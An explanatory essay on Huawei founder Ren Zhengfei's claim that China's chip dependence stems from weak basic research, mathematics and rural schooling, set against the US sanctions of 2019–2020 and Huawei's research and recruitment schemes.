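# Ren Zhengfei on basic research, mathematics and talent as the route to chip independence

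## Huawei, the US sanctions and how chips are made

Ren Zhengfei is the founder and chief executive of Huawei, a Chinese company that makes telecommunications equipment and smartphones. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs computer chips. In May 2019 the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology, and tightened the restrictions twice in 2020. Ren has argued since 2019 that China is weak in chips because it is weak in basic theory and in the schools that produce theorists. Whether he is right depends on which parts of chipmaking Huawei could do for itself.

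Ren built Huawei in Shenzhen over three decades. By 2019 it employed 80,000 to 90,000 research and development engineers, Ren said in *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media* (2019), Huawei's transcript of a long press conference. When a journalist asked how Huawei had come to make its own chips, Ren said that in the early 2000s he had agreed to sell the company to an American one for about 10 billion dollars, but the buyer's board got a new chair, who rejected the deal. Ren's younger executives then opposed any other sale. He told them that Huawei would one day meet the United States at the top of the industry and needed to prepare for it.

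### From design to finished chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold billions of tiny electrical switches, called transistors, and the wires that connect them. Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divide its production into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Some companies, such as Intel, do all of this themselves. Others, such as HiSilicon, only design and sell chips, and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make them. HiSilicon's main foundry was TSMC in Taiwan.

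Designers decide what the chip must do, draw up its logic, turn the logic into a physical layout, and check that the result will work. Engineers could draw the layout by hand until the 1970s, but chips with billions of components require specialised software, called electronic design automation. Three firms (Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor) reportedly held 70 per cent of the world market for this software in 2021, according to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Designers also license ready-made blocks. Huawei excelled at design, but even there it depended on foreign tools. Its design arm, HiSilicon, licensed blocks from Arm, a British company, and a Reuters report that TechCentral carried in August 2020 described HiSilicon as reliant on Cadence or Synopsys for software.

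At a Berlin trade show in 2018, Huawei unveiled the Kirin 980, a phone processor of the "7-nanometre" generation, narrowly beating Apple to announcing one (Barrett, 2018, *Huawei Announces the World’s First 7-Nanometer Chipset, Beating Apple to the Punch*). Khan and colleagues judged HiSilicon's Ascend 910, an AI training chip manufactured by TSMC, competitive with those of leading firms.

To make a chip from a design, a fabrication plant starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds the chip on it in layers, sometimes dozens. For each layer, one machine deposits a film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves the coating wherever it falls. Etching tools carve the exposed pattern into the film below. The plant then cleans and flattens the wafer before starting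 the next layer. Every step needs its own precision equipment, and the plant uses inspection tools to check for errors throughout.

In the last stage, a plant cuts the wafer into chips, mounts and wires each one, encloses it in a protective casing and tests it. This work takes more labour and has the lowest barriers to entry, and China was already good at it.

Khan and colleagues estimated the shares below for 2019, counting each firm by the country of its headquarters.

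| Segment | Leading shares | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | US 96% | under 1% |
| Licensed design blocks | US 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Chip design | US 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Fabrication equipment | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Fabrication | US 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Taiwan 29%, US 28% | 14% |

The fabrication row makes everyone but Taiwan look stronger at the leading edge than they were, because it combines old plants with new ones and counts companies like Intel that made chips to their own designs. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* that Taiwan had 92 per cent of manufacturing capacity below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the other 8 per cent. China's most advanced foundry, SMIC, had reached the 14-nanometre generation, but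 it could process only 6,000 wafers a month at that level, which Khan and colleagues estimated was 0.2 per cent of the world's capacity for logic chips of 16 nanometres or finer.

### Moore's law and EUV lithography

Those nanometre figures label generations of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means transistors are packed more closely. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The step from the 7-nanometre generation of 2018 to the 5-nanometre generation of 2020 fitted this pattern, roughly doubling the density. Engineers have to find a way to achieve each doubling, which no law of physics guarantees. A foundry that misses a generation makes chips that are slower or use more power than its rivals'.

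Progress in chipmaking depends heavily on lithography, because a machine cannot easily print lines much finer than the wavelength of its light. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With a layer of water and clever engineering, they can make chip generations down to 7 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and Khan and colleagues considered it necessary for mass production at 5 nanometres.

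Lasers produce that light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass both absorb it, so the process has to run in a vacuum, with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. A machine cost about 350 million dollars in 2023 and weighs about 180 tonnes, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines. ASML makes perhaps 15 per cent of each machine itself and relies for the rest on about 5,000 suppliers, including the German optics firm Zeiss. The Dutch government does not let Chinese firms buy one. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019) identified lithography equipment as the key choke point in China's supply of AI chips nine months before Huawei lost its foundry.

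The machine's history also illustrates a distinction Ren relies on heavily. Basic research seeks to understand how something works, with no particular product in mind, while applied research tries to solve a specific practical problem. When American researchers began trying to form images with soft X-rays in 1981, they were thinking of microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT considered using the idea for chips in 1984, but his audience did not seem to believe him when he presented his first results two years later. Reviewers for the US government were just as unreceptive to a similar proposal from Bell Laboratories because they thought nobody would ever need to print such small features. VerWey dates the phase of fundamental research and demonstration from 1981 to 1992 and the applied phase from 1993 to 1997. Industry then needed two more decades,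 and the first consumer electronics with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019, the year of the first sanctions on Huawei.

### The sanctions

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that may receive American goods and technology only under licence. On 16 May 2019 it added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates, including HiSilicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites as the main ground a criminal indictment accusing Huawei of supplying American goods and services to Iran without permission. Anyone who wanted to sell Huawei an item covered by US export rules now had to apply for a licence, and officials would start from a presumption of refusal. A temporary licence, which the department renewed several times, allowed certain transactions to continue.

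This first measure stopped American companies from selling chips to Huawei, but TSMC, which is not American, kept making the chips that HiSilicon designed.

The department moved to close the gap on 15 May 2020. Its new rule placed a foreign-made chip under American control if Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced the design and the foundry had used essential equipment derived from American technology (Federal Register, 2020). Every advanced foundry used such equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that month. The department allowed 120 days for chips already in production, until midnight on 14 September.

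Huawei could still hope to buy chips designed by other companies. On 10 August 2020 Fortune (2020) quoted an analyst who expected MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer that also used TSMC, to replace much of the lost supply. A week later the Commerce Department (2020) closed off that option too by extending the control to any chip made with American software or technology, whoever had designed it, if a listed Huawei company was party to the sale. The department also added 38 more affiliates to the list and let the temporary licence lapse.

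From 15 September 2020, Huawei could not have its own advanced chips made or freely buy those of other companies. The US government later licensed some sales, then revoked some of those licences. In May 2024 it withdrew permission for Intel and Qualcomm to supply chips for Huawei's personal computers, according to TechNode's *Huawei's PC chipset contingency plan does not exist, Huawei staff say* (2024).

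Later controls targeted chipmaking equipment, and therefore Chinese chipmaking as a whole. Khan and colleagues had argued in January 2021 that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restricted equipment and materials, Chinese foundries might be unable to build advanced capacity. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of equipment for advanced chipmaking, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. The controls also created customers for Chinese toolmakers. According to The Republic of Agora (2024), by late 2024 China's chip industry had turned rapidly towards domestic technology with government funding, while suppliers from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and elsewhere had picked up business that American firms had lost.

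### The "spare tires" and the claim of May 2019

On 17 May 2019 He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chipmaker HiSilicon, wrote to her staff that the company had spent years preparing for a day when it could get no advanced American chips. She called the backups "spare tires", and Sixth Tone's *Blocked From US Market, Huawei Chipmaker Pens Scathing Letter* reported that she said they had secured the supply of most products. Four days later Ren went further, telling Chinese journalists, "We can manufacture all the high-end chips we need ourselves."

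Ren had some grounds for confidence. He said that in normal times Huawei followed a "1+1" policy, taking half of its chips from American companies and half from its own designers, even though its own cost much less. Another Huawei executive's figures for 2018 put the in-house share lower, at roughly a quarter of the total by value, with about 7.5 billion dollars' worth of chips from HiSilicon and some 21 billion from outside sellers. Both accounts can be true if Huawei's own chips were cheap enough. Ren also conceded that some minor products had no backup and would disappear.

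The word "manufacture" was a problem because Huawei outsourced production to its suppliers, as Ren said later in the same press conference. A reporter from *Financial Weekly* asked whether Washington might put pressure on TSMC, given that Huawei did not control the whole production chain. Ren told him not to worry too much, since "this is not happening", but Washington did put pressure on TSMC within a year.

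The consultancy Jefferies pointed out in the week of the listing that HiSilicon could not replace certain chipmaking tools that only American firms supplied, as Caixin's *Huawei Unit Says It Can Help Ensure Chip Supply Without U.S. Tech* (2019) reported. By August 2019 Ren was telling employees that the company faced a "live or die moment", in a memo quoted in Caixin's *Huawei Founder Sees ‘Live or Die Moment’ in U.S. Pressure* (2019).

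Ren's "spare tires", the backup chips Huawei had designed itself, suited the sanctions of 2019 because they could replace American chips as long as a foundry would make them. They were of little use against the rules of 2020, which cut off Huawei's access to the foundry. That August, just after Huawei had overtaken Samsung as the world's largest seller of phones, the head of its consumer business, Richard Yu, announced that production of its best processor, the Kirin 9000, and its AI chips would stop on 15 September. He regretted that Huawei had invested in designing chips but not in making them, according to Caixin's *Huawei Says Supply of Flagship Chipsets to End Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

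No Chinese plant could step in. SMIC made a HiSilicon processor, the Kirin 710A, but it was for cheap phones. The Wire China's *The Chip Choke Point* (2021) put China five to ten years behind the leading edge.

Like Yu, Ren saw manufacturing as the point of failure. On a tour of Beijing universities in September 2020, he told his hosts that Chinese manufacturing could not yet make the advanced chips that Huawei designed, as Shen (2020) reported in *Huawei Founder Says Chinese Tech Research Is Similar to U.S.’*. There are different explanations for why Chinese manufacturing was behind. In *华为芯片断供 “卡脖子”倒逼攻坚*, a Chinese newspaper article from the week the ban took effect, Li Yunshu (李云舒) quotes the engineer Wu Hequan, who blamed the country's industrial base in precision manufacturing, fine chemicals and materials. According to the article, too little basic research also left China unable to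 keep up once chip features shrank from micrometres to nanometres.

The history of EUV gives some support to both explanations. The research began with people who were not thinking about chips, which is the kind of evidence Ren uses. Yet much of it was published openly in journals and conference papers from the 1980s on, and still only one company can build the machine. This leaves open whether China lacked equipment that others would not sell it, or the knowledge and people to build its own.

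## Ren's argument that chips need theory and theory needs schools

At a May 2019 press conference, Ren said Huawei could manufacture every high-end chip it needed, but he also called China weak in basic theory. He said the gap between Huawei and certain American companies was quite small, while the gap between China and the United States was huge.

Ren did not think money alone could make China independent in chips. In Huawei's transcript, he said money may be enough for bridges, roads and houses, but chips also need physicists and chemists, and China had already spent a lot of money on its electronics industry without success. He traced the problem back through mathematics and the universities to the pay of village schoolteachers.

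### From chips to village schools

Ren never explained in one place why a chip should need theory. In the transcript, Zhu Guangping, who was answering questions alongside him, came closest to explaining it. Zhu said that a hoe is easy to make and experiments can test which shape is best, but only theory can explain the result or show where the limits are. Similarly, a chip plant that worked purely by trial and error could copy a known process, but when the process stopped improving, its engineers could not tell whether they had reached a physical limit or made a mistake.

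Ren used Huawei's P30 phone as an example. He said it took good pictures because its camera calculates the image as well as capturing it, and mathematics can restore weak light signals. He gave mathematicians most of the credit for the company's rapid progress in phones.

Ren estimated that a fundamental theory takes several decades to develop, and he doubted that Chinese academics were using the time well. He complained of "bubbles" in academia, scholars who shouted slogans, and doctoral papers with little real insight. He also told a story about a theorist whose talent China had wasted. When Deng Xiaoping went to Britain to buy Spey jet engines, the British thanked him for the contribution of Chinese scientists. Deng came home, looked for the man responsible, Wu Zhonghua, and found him raising pigs in Hubei province. Ren wrongly credited Wu with inventing the jet engine, but his complaint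 was that China had never built on Wu's work.

Ren linked theory to schools before the sanctions. In January 2019, four months before the Entity List decision, he told Chinese reporters that no country could succeed at basic research without giving its children a solid basic education, above all in the countryside. Huawei's *In His Own Words*, a collection of his interviews, gives his reasoning. Teachers earn little, so able students avoid teacher training, and children stop studying when they see that learning does not lead to good pay. An earlier generation had sent some of its brightest people, including Mao Zedong, to teachers' colleges, and they had taught others in turn, but Ren thought that cycle had broken.

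Ren's parents taught in a remote mountain town in Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, and would not let their children become teachers. But he had read that in Shenzhen, where teachers are well paid, 253 people applied for one post. He cared most about the early years because he believed imagination and creativity develop best before the age of ten, as he said in an interview excerpted in CnTechPost's *Ren Zhengfei* (2020).

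Rural schools matter in particular because mathematical talent can presumably turn up anywhere, and a great many Chinese children live far from a good school. The *21st Century Business Herald*, a Chinese newspaper that backed Ren in a comment carried by China Daily, reckoned that poor rural schooling and the shortage of good teachers kept nearly half of the country's school-age children from realising their potential. If that is roughly right, China chooses its physicists from only about half the people it could, and extra money for universities comes too late to help the rest.

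The remedy is slow. Ren hoped that most rural children could earn master's or doctoral degrees within 20 to 30 years, according to Pandaily's *Strong Education Foundation Will Shape China Into A Truly Prosperous Country*. In January 2019, he said China would have to spend 50 or 60 years, or even a century, transforming its education to compete with the West. A child who started school that year might finish a doctorate around 2040 and only then begin work on a theory that could take decades more.

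In the meantime Ren wanted China to draw on scientists abroad. He said it should set up research centres wherever the right people lived, and make it easier for foreign and returning researchers to settle in China. The obstacles he listed were high income tax, trouble finding school places, and the *hukou*, the household registration without which a newcomer in some cities could not buy a car. He thought the timing was good, since the United States was making Chinese scientists feel unwelcome. He admired the spirit of "independent innovation", a popular slogan for developing technology at home, but said that a country that insisted on doing everything alone would waste precious time.

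Huawei could pay for research centres abroad, but it could not fix the schools on which the rest of Ren's plan depended. Two reporters asked him in May 2019 what the company would do for basic education, and he told both that this was the government's job. Huawei had helped to establish one school, Tsinglan, but it had about 2,000 pupils and, Ren admitted, extremely high fees.

### The university visits of 2020

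By the summer of 2020 Huawei was about to lose its foundry. From 29 to 31 July Ren visited Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan universities in Shanghai, then Southeast and Nanjing universities in Nanjing. Two executives, He Tingbo of HiSilicon and He Wenwei, went with him. They discussed fundamental research, the training of engineers and scientists, and cooperation with industry, according to Global Times' *Huawei founder's visits to top universities spotlight homegrown talent development* (2020).

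The universities wanted things from Huawei too. At Southeast University, a Huawei partner for more than 20 years, Ren praised the teachers as the sparks who light the way for students. The university's president, Zhang Guangjun, proposed that the two train leading talent and do research together (Jiangsu Department of Education, *Southeast University, Huawei to strengthen cooperation*, 2020).

CnTechPost's *Ren Zhengfei says he will never hate US* (2020) summarises the minutes released afterwards. In them, Ren hoped that in 10 or 20 years Chinese universities would take on the burden of catching up with the world's centres of theory. Huawei had once treated the United States as its base for theoretical work. After the Entity List decision, it moved that investment to Russia, where it hired more scientists and raised their pay. Having had to move this work once, Huawei had good reason to want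 some of it done in China. Ren said some American politicians wanted Huawei dead, but he did not blame America as a whole. He remained open to foreign science, saying that anyone who wanted to be strong had to learn from everyone, including enemies.

He made a second tour in September, the month the ban took effect, and this time visited Peking University, Tsinghua and others in Beijing. Huawei posted his comments on its online forum on 27 October. In them, Shen reported, Ren said that American science was utilitarian before the Second World War. It relied on European discoveries and neglected basic research, which led to short-lived industries. Towards the end of the war the country turned to basic research and in time came to lead it. He thought China should learn from that history.

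The comparison is encouraging because it suggests that a country can go from borrowing theory to leading in it within a generation or so. But it also complicates Ren's argument, because the United States was already the world's largest industrial economy when it relied on European science. Weak basic research had not stopped it from making things. Ren could reply that borrowing works only while other countries allow it, and that China could no longer count on this. That reply would be stronger if the United States had been withholding science from Huawei, but it was mostly withholding chips, software and the use of machines.

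China Daily's *Opening-up the only way forward to success* (2020) printed a condensed excerpt from the same talks, in which Ren returned to the subject of rural children. He said another Einstein might be among them, and that the government would do better to make sure poor children could eat meat every day than to build big houses. He wanted schools to teach gifted pupils differently, because uniform teaching does not produce geniuses. He also said that only a few Chinese companies could afford basic research. Huawei was one of them, so universities mattered more to the country than to Huawei.

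### From the front page to the programming contest

Ren returned to Shanghai Jiao Tong in February 2023 and visited Sichuan University in June 2024. In June 2025 he reached a far larger audience through an interview on the front page of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Schneider (2025) published an annotated translation in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* and took the interview's placement as a sign of how much the leadership cared about the subject.

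Ren admitted that Huawei's individual chips were a generation behind America's, but said that the company got usable results by using mathematics and linking many chips together. He said the real bottlenecks were education and the supply of talent. Without theory, he argued, there would be no breakthroughs, and China would not catch up with the United States.

Ren also argued that foreign products are expensive partly because the price includes the maker's basic research. Since China pays for basic research whether or not it does any, he reasoned, it may as well pay its own people. The point is fair but incomplete, because a buyer of imported chips pays only a share of the research behind them, while a country that starts from nothing must pay for all of it, including the attempts that fail.

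For much of the interview, Ren asked for patience with theorists, whom he called lonely. He said that basic research generally takes 10 or 20 years or longer, and that people who do not understand it should not judge it. He gave the example of Luo Dengyi, an agricultural scientist who found in the 1940s that a wild fruit from Guizhou was very rich in vitamin C. Nearly a century passed before the province made a successful drink from it. Ren also cited Einstein's prediction that light bends, which he wrongly said took a hundred years to prove. Astronomers confirmed it in 1919, within a few years of the prediction.

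Schneider noticed that Ren wavered on how worried to be about chips. Early in the interview, Ren said Huawei's chips were behind, and near the end he said there was no need to worry about them. Schneider also pointed out that both Huawei and the Chinese government gain if Washington underestimates what China can make. Because the interview appeared in a party newspaper, I think it is good evidence of what Ren wanted people to hear about the bottleneck but weaker evidence of where the bottleneck was.

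In November 2025 Ren met coaches and winners from the International Collegiate Programming Contest at Huawei's campus by Lianqiu Lake. A coach from Shanghai Jiao Tong told him that China could not rely for ever on attracting talent from abroad, and asked how it should invest in education now that so many advances came from industry. Ren answered that universities and companies have different jobs. He said universities should try to go "from zero to one", and that it does not matter if they fail, because the attempt trains people. Companies then turn the resulting theories into products. He warned that both may go backwards if they mix up their goals. Later he told a doctoral student from Princeton that theorists should not worry about applications, and that Huawei works on technology and leaves science to others, according to Huawei's *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake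 Campus* (2025).

That is a change of emphasis. In January 2019 he had warned that a company that waited for others to do the basic research might fall far behind, and as recently as June 2025 he had described Huawei's own basic research as essential. He had also become more hopeful about remote villages, where children could now take online courses from famous universities, though they still needed skilled tutors. And he spoke of skilled workers in chipmaking and precision manufacturing, whom he had hardly mentioned in 2019. Three years earlier Huawei had recruited more than 3,000 graduates from universities in remote regions, and they had since qualified for this work.

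Ren believed throughout that theory comes before breakthroughs and education before theory, and he never stopped wanting foreign scientists. In 2019 he talked mostly about research centres abroad as the source of this theory, but from 2020 he asked more of Chinese universities.

### How well the diagnosis holds up

President Xi Jinping said at a meeting in Shanghai on 30 April 2026 that China puts a little over 7 per cent of its research and development spending into basic research, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in the leading scientific nations, which he did not name. To reach even 15 per cent without raising total research and development spending, China would have to roughly double its basic research budget.

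The figure fits Ren's complaint, but it cannot show that weak theory is holding back Chinese chips. It covers every field from astronomy to medicine, and because it is a share, a country that spends heavily on developing products will score low even if its laboratories are well funded. On Ren's own timetable, money spent on theory in 2026 will affect chips in the 2040s, so today's chips depend on what China spent, and whom it taught, a generation ago.

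Xi's speech, which the party journal *Qiushi* published in September 2026, overlaps with Ren's argument in many places. Xi called basic research the source of the whole scientific system and said it ultimately depends on talented people. He wanted stronger mathematics, physics and chemistry, steady long-term funding, and tolerance of failure. He complained that some local governments and institutions still neglected basic research, which he blamed on officials' mistaken ideas of what counts as an achievement. Xinhua's *Xi's article on advancing basic research to be published* (2026) also reports his call for more openness and international cooperation.

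Xi and Ren differ over who should direct research. Xi wants it to start from the country's urgent and long-term needs, with the state organising the effort, while Ren tells theorists to forget about usefulness. Xi's plans for schools and universities focus on finding and training exceptional students early, whereas Ren's first concern is the pay and standing of ordinary teachers.

Ren was making this argument by January 2019. In *Speech at the Symposium of Scientists*, Xi (2020) urged more investment in basic research, better university training and the recruitment of foreign scientists. He gave the speech in the same month as Ren's tour of Beijing, but there is no evidence that either man got the idea from the other. Xi's agreement adds little support for Ren's diagnosis, because Xi offered no separate evidence about chips.

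A sceptic can object that theory, unlike every other ingredient of chipmaking, can't be embargoed, because scientists publish it. They published much of the early work on EUV lithography, and a student in Nanjing can read it as easily as one in California. On this view, if China lacks only what others refuse to sell, it lacks machines rather than theory.

In a May 2019 interview, Ren argued that a published theory is useful only to people with the training to use it. His main example was a mathematics paper by Erdal Arikan, a Turkish professor, which he described as the origin of the 5G standards. Huawei found the paper two months after it came out, and thousands of employees then spent a decade turning it into technology and standards. Few companies could have done this, although anyone could have read the paper. Huawei ended up with about 27 per cent of the essential 5G patents, more than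 any other company.

Ren also told a story about stealth aircraft, in which Soviet mathematicians worked out in the 1950s that a surface cut like a diamond could hide an aircraft from radar. The Soviet Union could not build such an aircraft, decided the idea was useless and allowed its publication. American readers recognized its value and needed 20 years to build the F-22 fighter. Parts of the story are inexact (the American aircraft with the diamond-like facets was the earlier F-117), but it illustrates how much work it takes to turn a paper into a machine.

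Both stories show that a country needs people who can understand theory and build on it, but they are poor evidence that it has to produce the theory itself. Arikan was Turkish and never worked for Huawei, yet Huawei gained the patents. The United States built the aircraft, although the mathematicians were Soviet. Ren gave similar examples in November 2025, when he mentioned that China makes very advanced hydroelectric generators from designs that originated in Austria, France and the United States. These examples don't weaken his case for better schools, because engineers need good schools as much as theorists do. His case for original theory then depends on his January 2019 claim that new discoveries now become products too quickly for latecomers to catch up, but the ten years Huawei spent on Arikan's paper are evidence against that claim.

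Ren also admitted, on the Beijing tour, that the immediate obstacle was Chinese manufacturing. This is consistent with the rest of his argument if weak theory caused the weak manufacturing, but improving theory would take much longer than Huawei's plans allowed. Sources at the company told Caixin that autumn that it hoped to have a chipmaking line independent of the United States by 2022, and reforming village schools could not have helped with that. His explanation is also hard to test, because one can trace almost any industrial weakness to a country's schools thirty years earlier.

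At the November 2025 meeting, Ren said that a 22-year-old Russian engineer at Huawei had invented an algorithm that might allow a better design for the units that multiply and add numbers inside the company's chips. Huawei had not used it, he explained, because the chip it had already designed was still not ready for production after six or seven years, and the company could not simply switch to a new structure. He did not say what was causing the delay.

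## How Huawei pays for theory and talent

Ren has given two very different figures for Huawei's annual spending on basic research. In 2023 he said the company spent about 3 to 5 billion dollars a year on fundamental theoretical research, TechNode reported. In the *People's Daily* interview of June 2025, he said about 60 billion yuan of an annual research and development budget of roughly 180 billion went to basic research. TMTPost's *Huawei Invests $25 Billion Annually in R&D* (2025) converts the 60 billion to 8.3 billion dollars. The other 120 billion yuan went to products, and Huawei assesses the people who spend it. The basic research money has no performance targets, according to Schneider's translation.

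If both figures measured the same thing, Huawei would have raised its spending on theory by at least two-thirds in about two years, while its whole research budget grew by less than a tenth. That growth would not have covered the increase, so Huawei would have had to take some of the money from product development while it was rebuilding its products under sanctions. The second figure probably covers more, because "no performance targets" describes how Huawei manages money, and a company can exempt a lot of long-range engineering from targets as well as theory. Ren said that Huawei's university partnerships have no such targets either.

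In 2019 Huawei had six or seven thousand specialists in basic research, according to *Huawei to Entice Global PhD Grads With USD290,000 Salaries* (Liao Shumin, 2019). It also had at least 700 mathematicians, 800 physicists and 120 chemists. At Huawei's 2023 spending per research employee, 60 billion yuan would support about 40,000 people.

China spent 277.8 billion yuan on basic research in 2025, according to CCTV's *从菲尔兹奖到基础科学无人区，丘成桐谈中国数学的下一程* (2026), a write-up of a television interview with the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau. Huawei's 60 billion would equal more than a fifth of that, although Huawei spends some of the money abroad. Yau defines basic research much more strictly, saying in August 2026 that only research driven by curiosity deserves the name, according to China Daily's *Shing-Tung Yau predicts China's rise as global mathematical powerhouse* (2026). Freedom from targets makes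 such research possible at Huawei, but it doesn't show how much of it the company does.

Huawei's total spending on research and development is easier to measure, and it is still rising. Huawei (2026) reported spending 192.3 billion yuan in 2025, or 21.8 per cent of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent another 121.4 billion, a quarter more than a year earlier and almost 26 per cent of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). Profit fell by 36 per cent in the same six months. Reuters' *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026) attributes the fall to more expensive inputs and the extra research. Huawei's employees own the company, so it has no outside shareholders to object to the lower profit.

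### The Russian mathematicians and SingleRAN

Ren's faith in mathematics goes back to the problem of making one base station serve several generations of mobile network. The mathematician Tang Tao (汤涛, 2019) writes in *华为 5G 与数学* that Huawei had been hiring mathematics PhDs since 1995 and opened an algorithm institute in Russia with several dozen mathematicians in 1999. Tang credits them with solving it.

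A base station for GSM, the second-generation (2G) standard, communicates with phones on several radio frequencies, called carriers, at once. The simplest design gives each carrier its own amplifier. Sending all the carriers through a single amplifier saves equipment and power, but they then interfere with one another.

An ideal amplifier would turn a signal *x* into *ax*, a larger copy. A real one produces roughly *ax + bx³*, where the second term is a small distortion. When the signal contains two carriers, at frequencies *f*₁ and *f*₂, the cubic term creates new signals at 2*f*₁ − *f*₂ and 2*f*₂ − *f*₁. For example, carriers at 940.0 and 940.6 megahertz produce unwanted signals at 939.4 and 941.2 megahertz, close enough to disturb other calls. A filter can't easily remove them because they are so close to the signals the operator wants to keep.

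Tang writes that the Russian team solved this with a nonlinear inverse function in a multi-dimensional space. That fits a technique called digital predistortion, in which engineers work out how the amplifier will distort a signal and apply the opposite distortion before the signal goes in. If the amplifier applies a function *f*, they look for a function *g* such that *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *ax*, so that the two distortions cancel. Finding *g* is hard because the amplifier's output also depends on the signal it received a moment earlier. This means *g* needs many recent values of the signal as inputs, which is presumably where Tang's many dimensions come from.

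Huawei became the first company to combine several GSM carriers in this way, Tang says, and went on to build SingleRAN, a base station that handles 2G, 3G and 4G (LTE). (RAN stands for "radio access network", the part of a mobile network that connects to phones.) Once one transmitter can handle a mixture of signals cleanly, much of the difference between the generations lies in digital processing, so an operator no longer needs separate equipment for each.

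This precedent supports Ren's case, because mathematics did work that would otherwise have required more hardware. In 2012 he told experts from Huawei's laboratories that physical methods of solving problems were close to saturation and that mathematical methods deserved more attention. But the mathematicians in Russia were working on a specific problem for a product that needed the solution, which is applied research by the usual definition. Huawei could also buy whatever amplifiers and chips the design needed in those years.

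### Laurent Lafforgue and the French centre

In 2016 Huawei announced a second mathematics institute, in France, with more than 80 researchers, all holding doctorates. Its engineers there contacted Laurent Lafforgue, who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2002. He held a permanent chair at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris and had no interest in applied mathematics. He is now a senior expert at Huawei's basic research centre.

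Lafforgue told reporters at Fudan University on 28 October 2026 how this came about. Jin Yezi (金叶子, 2026), in *投身产业界的菲尔兹奖得主，谈为何要押注“未知”*, reports that when Huawei's engineers first invited him to speak at a conference, he replied that he had nothing to say that would interest them. He refused a second invitation but reluctantly accepted a third, and gave a talk on the main ideas of topos theory without the technical details. A topos is a very general kind of mathematical space, which mathematicians can use to carry ideas from one field into another. The engineers were keen, and thought the theory might be useful in artificial intelligence.

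During the talk Lafforgue mentioned Évariste Galois, mainly because he found it romantic that the mathematician had died at 20. Afterwards he learned that communications engineers in the room were already using Galois's theory in error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. Many of these codes use finite fields, which Galois introduced. A finite field is a number system with finitely many numbers in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. Lafforgue said that finite fields had been pure mathematics for about 150 years and now underlie Wi-Fi. He concluded that nobody can know in advance which mathematics will find a use. After several more years of such exchanges, he went to work in industry.

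His reasoning supports Ren's decision to exempt theorists from targets, because setting a target requires knowing what the work is for. It is less helpful as a business case, since a company cannot wait 150 years, and by the time engineers needed finite fields, anyone could use them. Huawei can reasonably hope that Lafforgue will notice early when an existing theory fits one of its problems. He did not name any Huawei product that uses topos theory.

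### Genius Youth

Huawei's main scheme for finding researchers less well known than Lafforgue is Genius Youth, which recruits people at the start of their careers. Ren approved it in June 2019, a month after the Entity List decision. According to DoNews (2026), in *具身智能“新帮派”，来自华为天才少年*, Huawei no longer had competitors to follow in some areas, and it wanted outsiders who could solve problems its existing organisation could not. Ren said he would hire 20 to 30 of them from around the world that year and 200 to 300 the next. He compared them to loaches, small fish that burrow through mud, because he expected them to wriggle through the company and liven it up.

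Huawei set three bands of annual pay:

| Band | Yuan a year |
|---|---|
| Top | 1,820,000 to 2,010,000 |
| Middle | 1,405,000 to 1,565,000 |
| Lowest | 896,000 to 1,008,000 |

By July 2019 Huawei had its first eight recruits, all new doctoral graduates. Four were to earn more than 1.4 million yuan, with a top salary of about 290,000 dollars, and the other four were in the lowest band. According to Tang, a Huawei employee with a doctorate in mathematics normally earned 500,000 to 700,000 yuan at the time, so the best-paid recruits earned roughly three times as much. The lowest band was less startling because, according to Liao Shumin, the average Huawei employee had received 1.1 million yuan in 2018.

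Huawei selects recruits in about seven stages, which Asia Business Daily's *Annual Salary 380 Million KRW, No Age or Education Requirements* lists as a document check, written tests and five rounds of interviews. Tian Qi, chief scientist of Huawei's AI laboratory, Noah's Ark, said the ideal candidate was 25 to 30 with a new doctorate. He promised recruits the freedom to experiment but expected their research to end up in Huawei's AI platforms, according to Chen (2021), in *Huawei hires 6 HUST graduates with high salaries*. HUST is Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan. Huawei did not always require a doctorate, since one of the six, Wu Minyan, had only a bachelor's degree.

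Published counts of the recruits differ widely. In 2021, Yuan Silai of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted eight in 2019 and five in 2020, while DoNews gives more than 300 for 2020 and 2021 together. Yuan's count for 2020 must be incomplete, because Chen names two people hired from HUST that year and DoNews names four others, six in all. Yuan was probably counting the recruits whose names had become public, often because a university was proud of them, whereas the DoNews figure would include everyone in the three bands. Even 300 over two years may have been fewer than Ren wanted, since his target for 2020 alone was 200 to 300.

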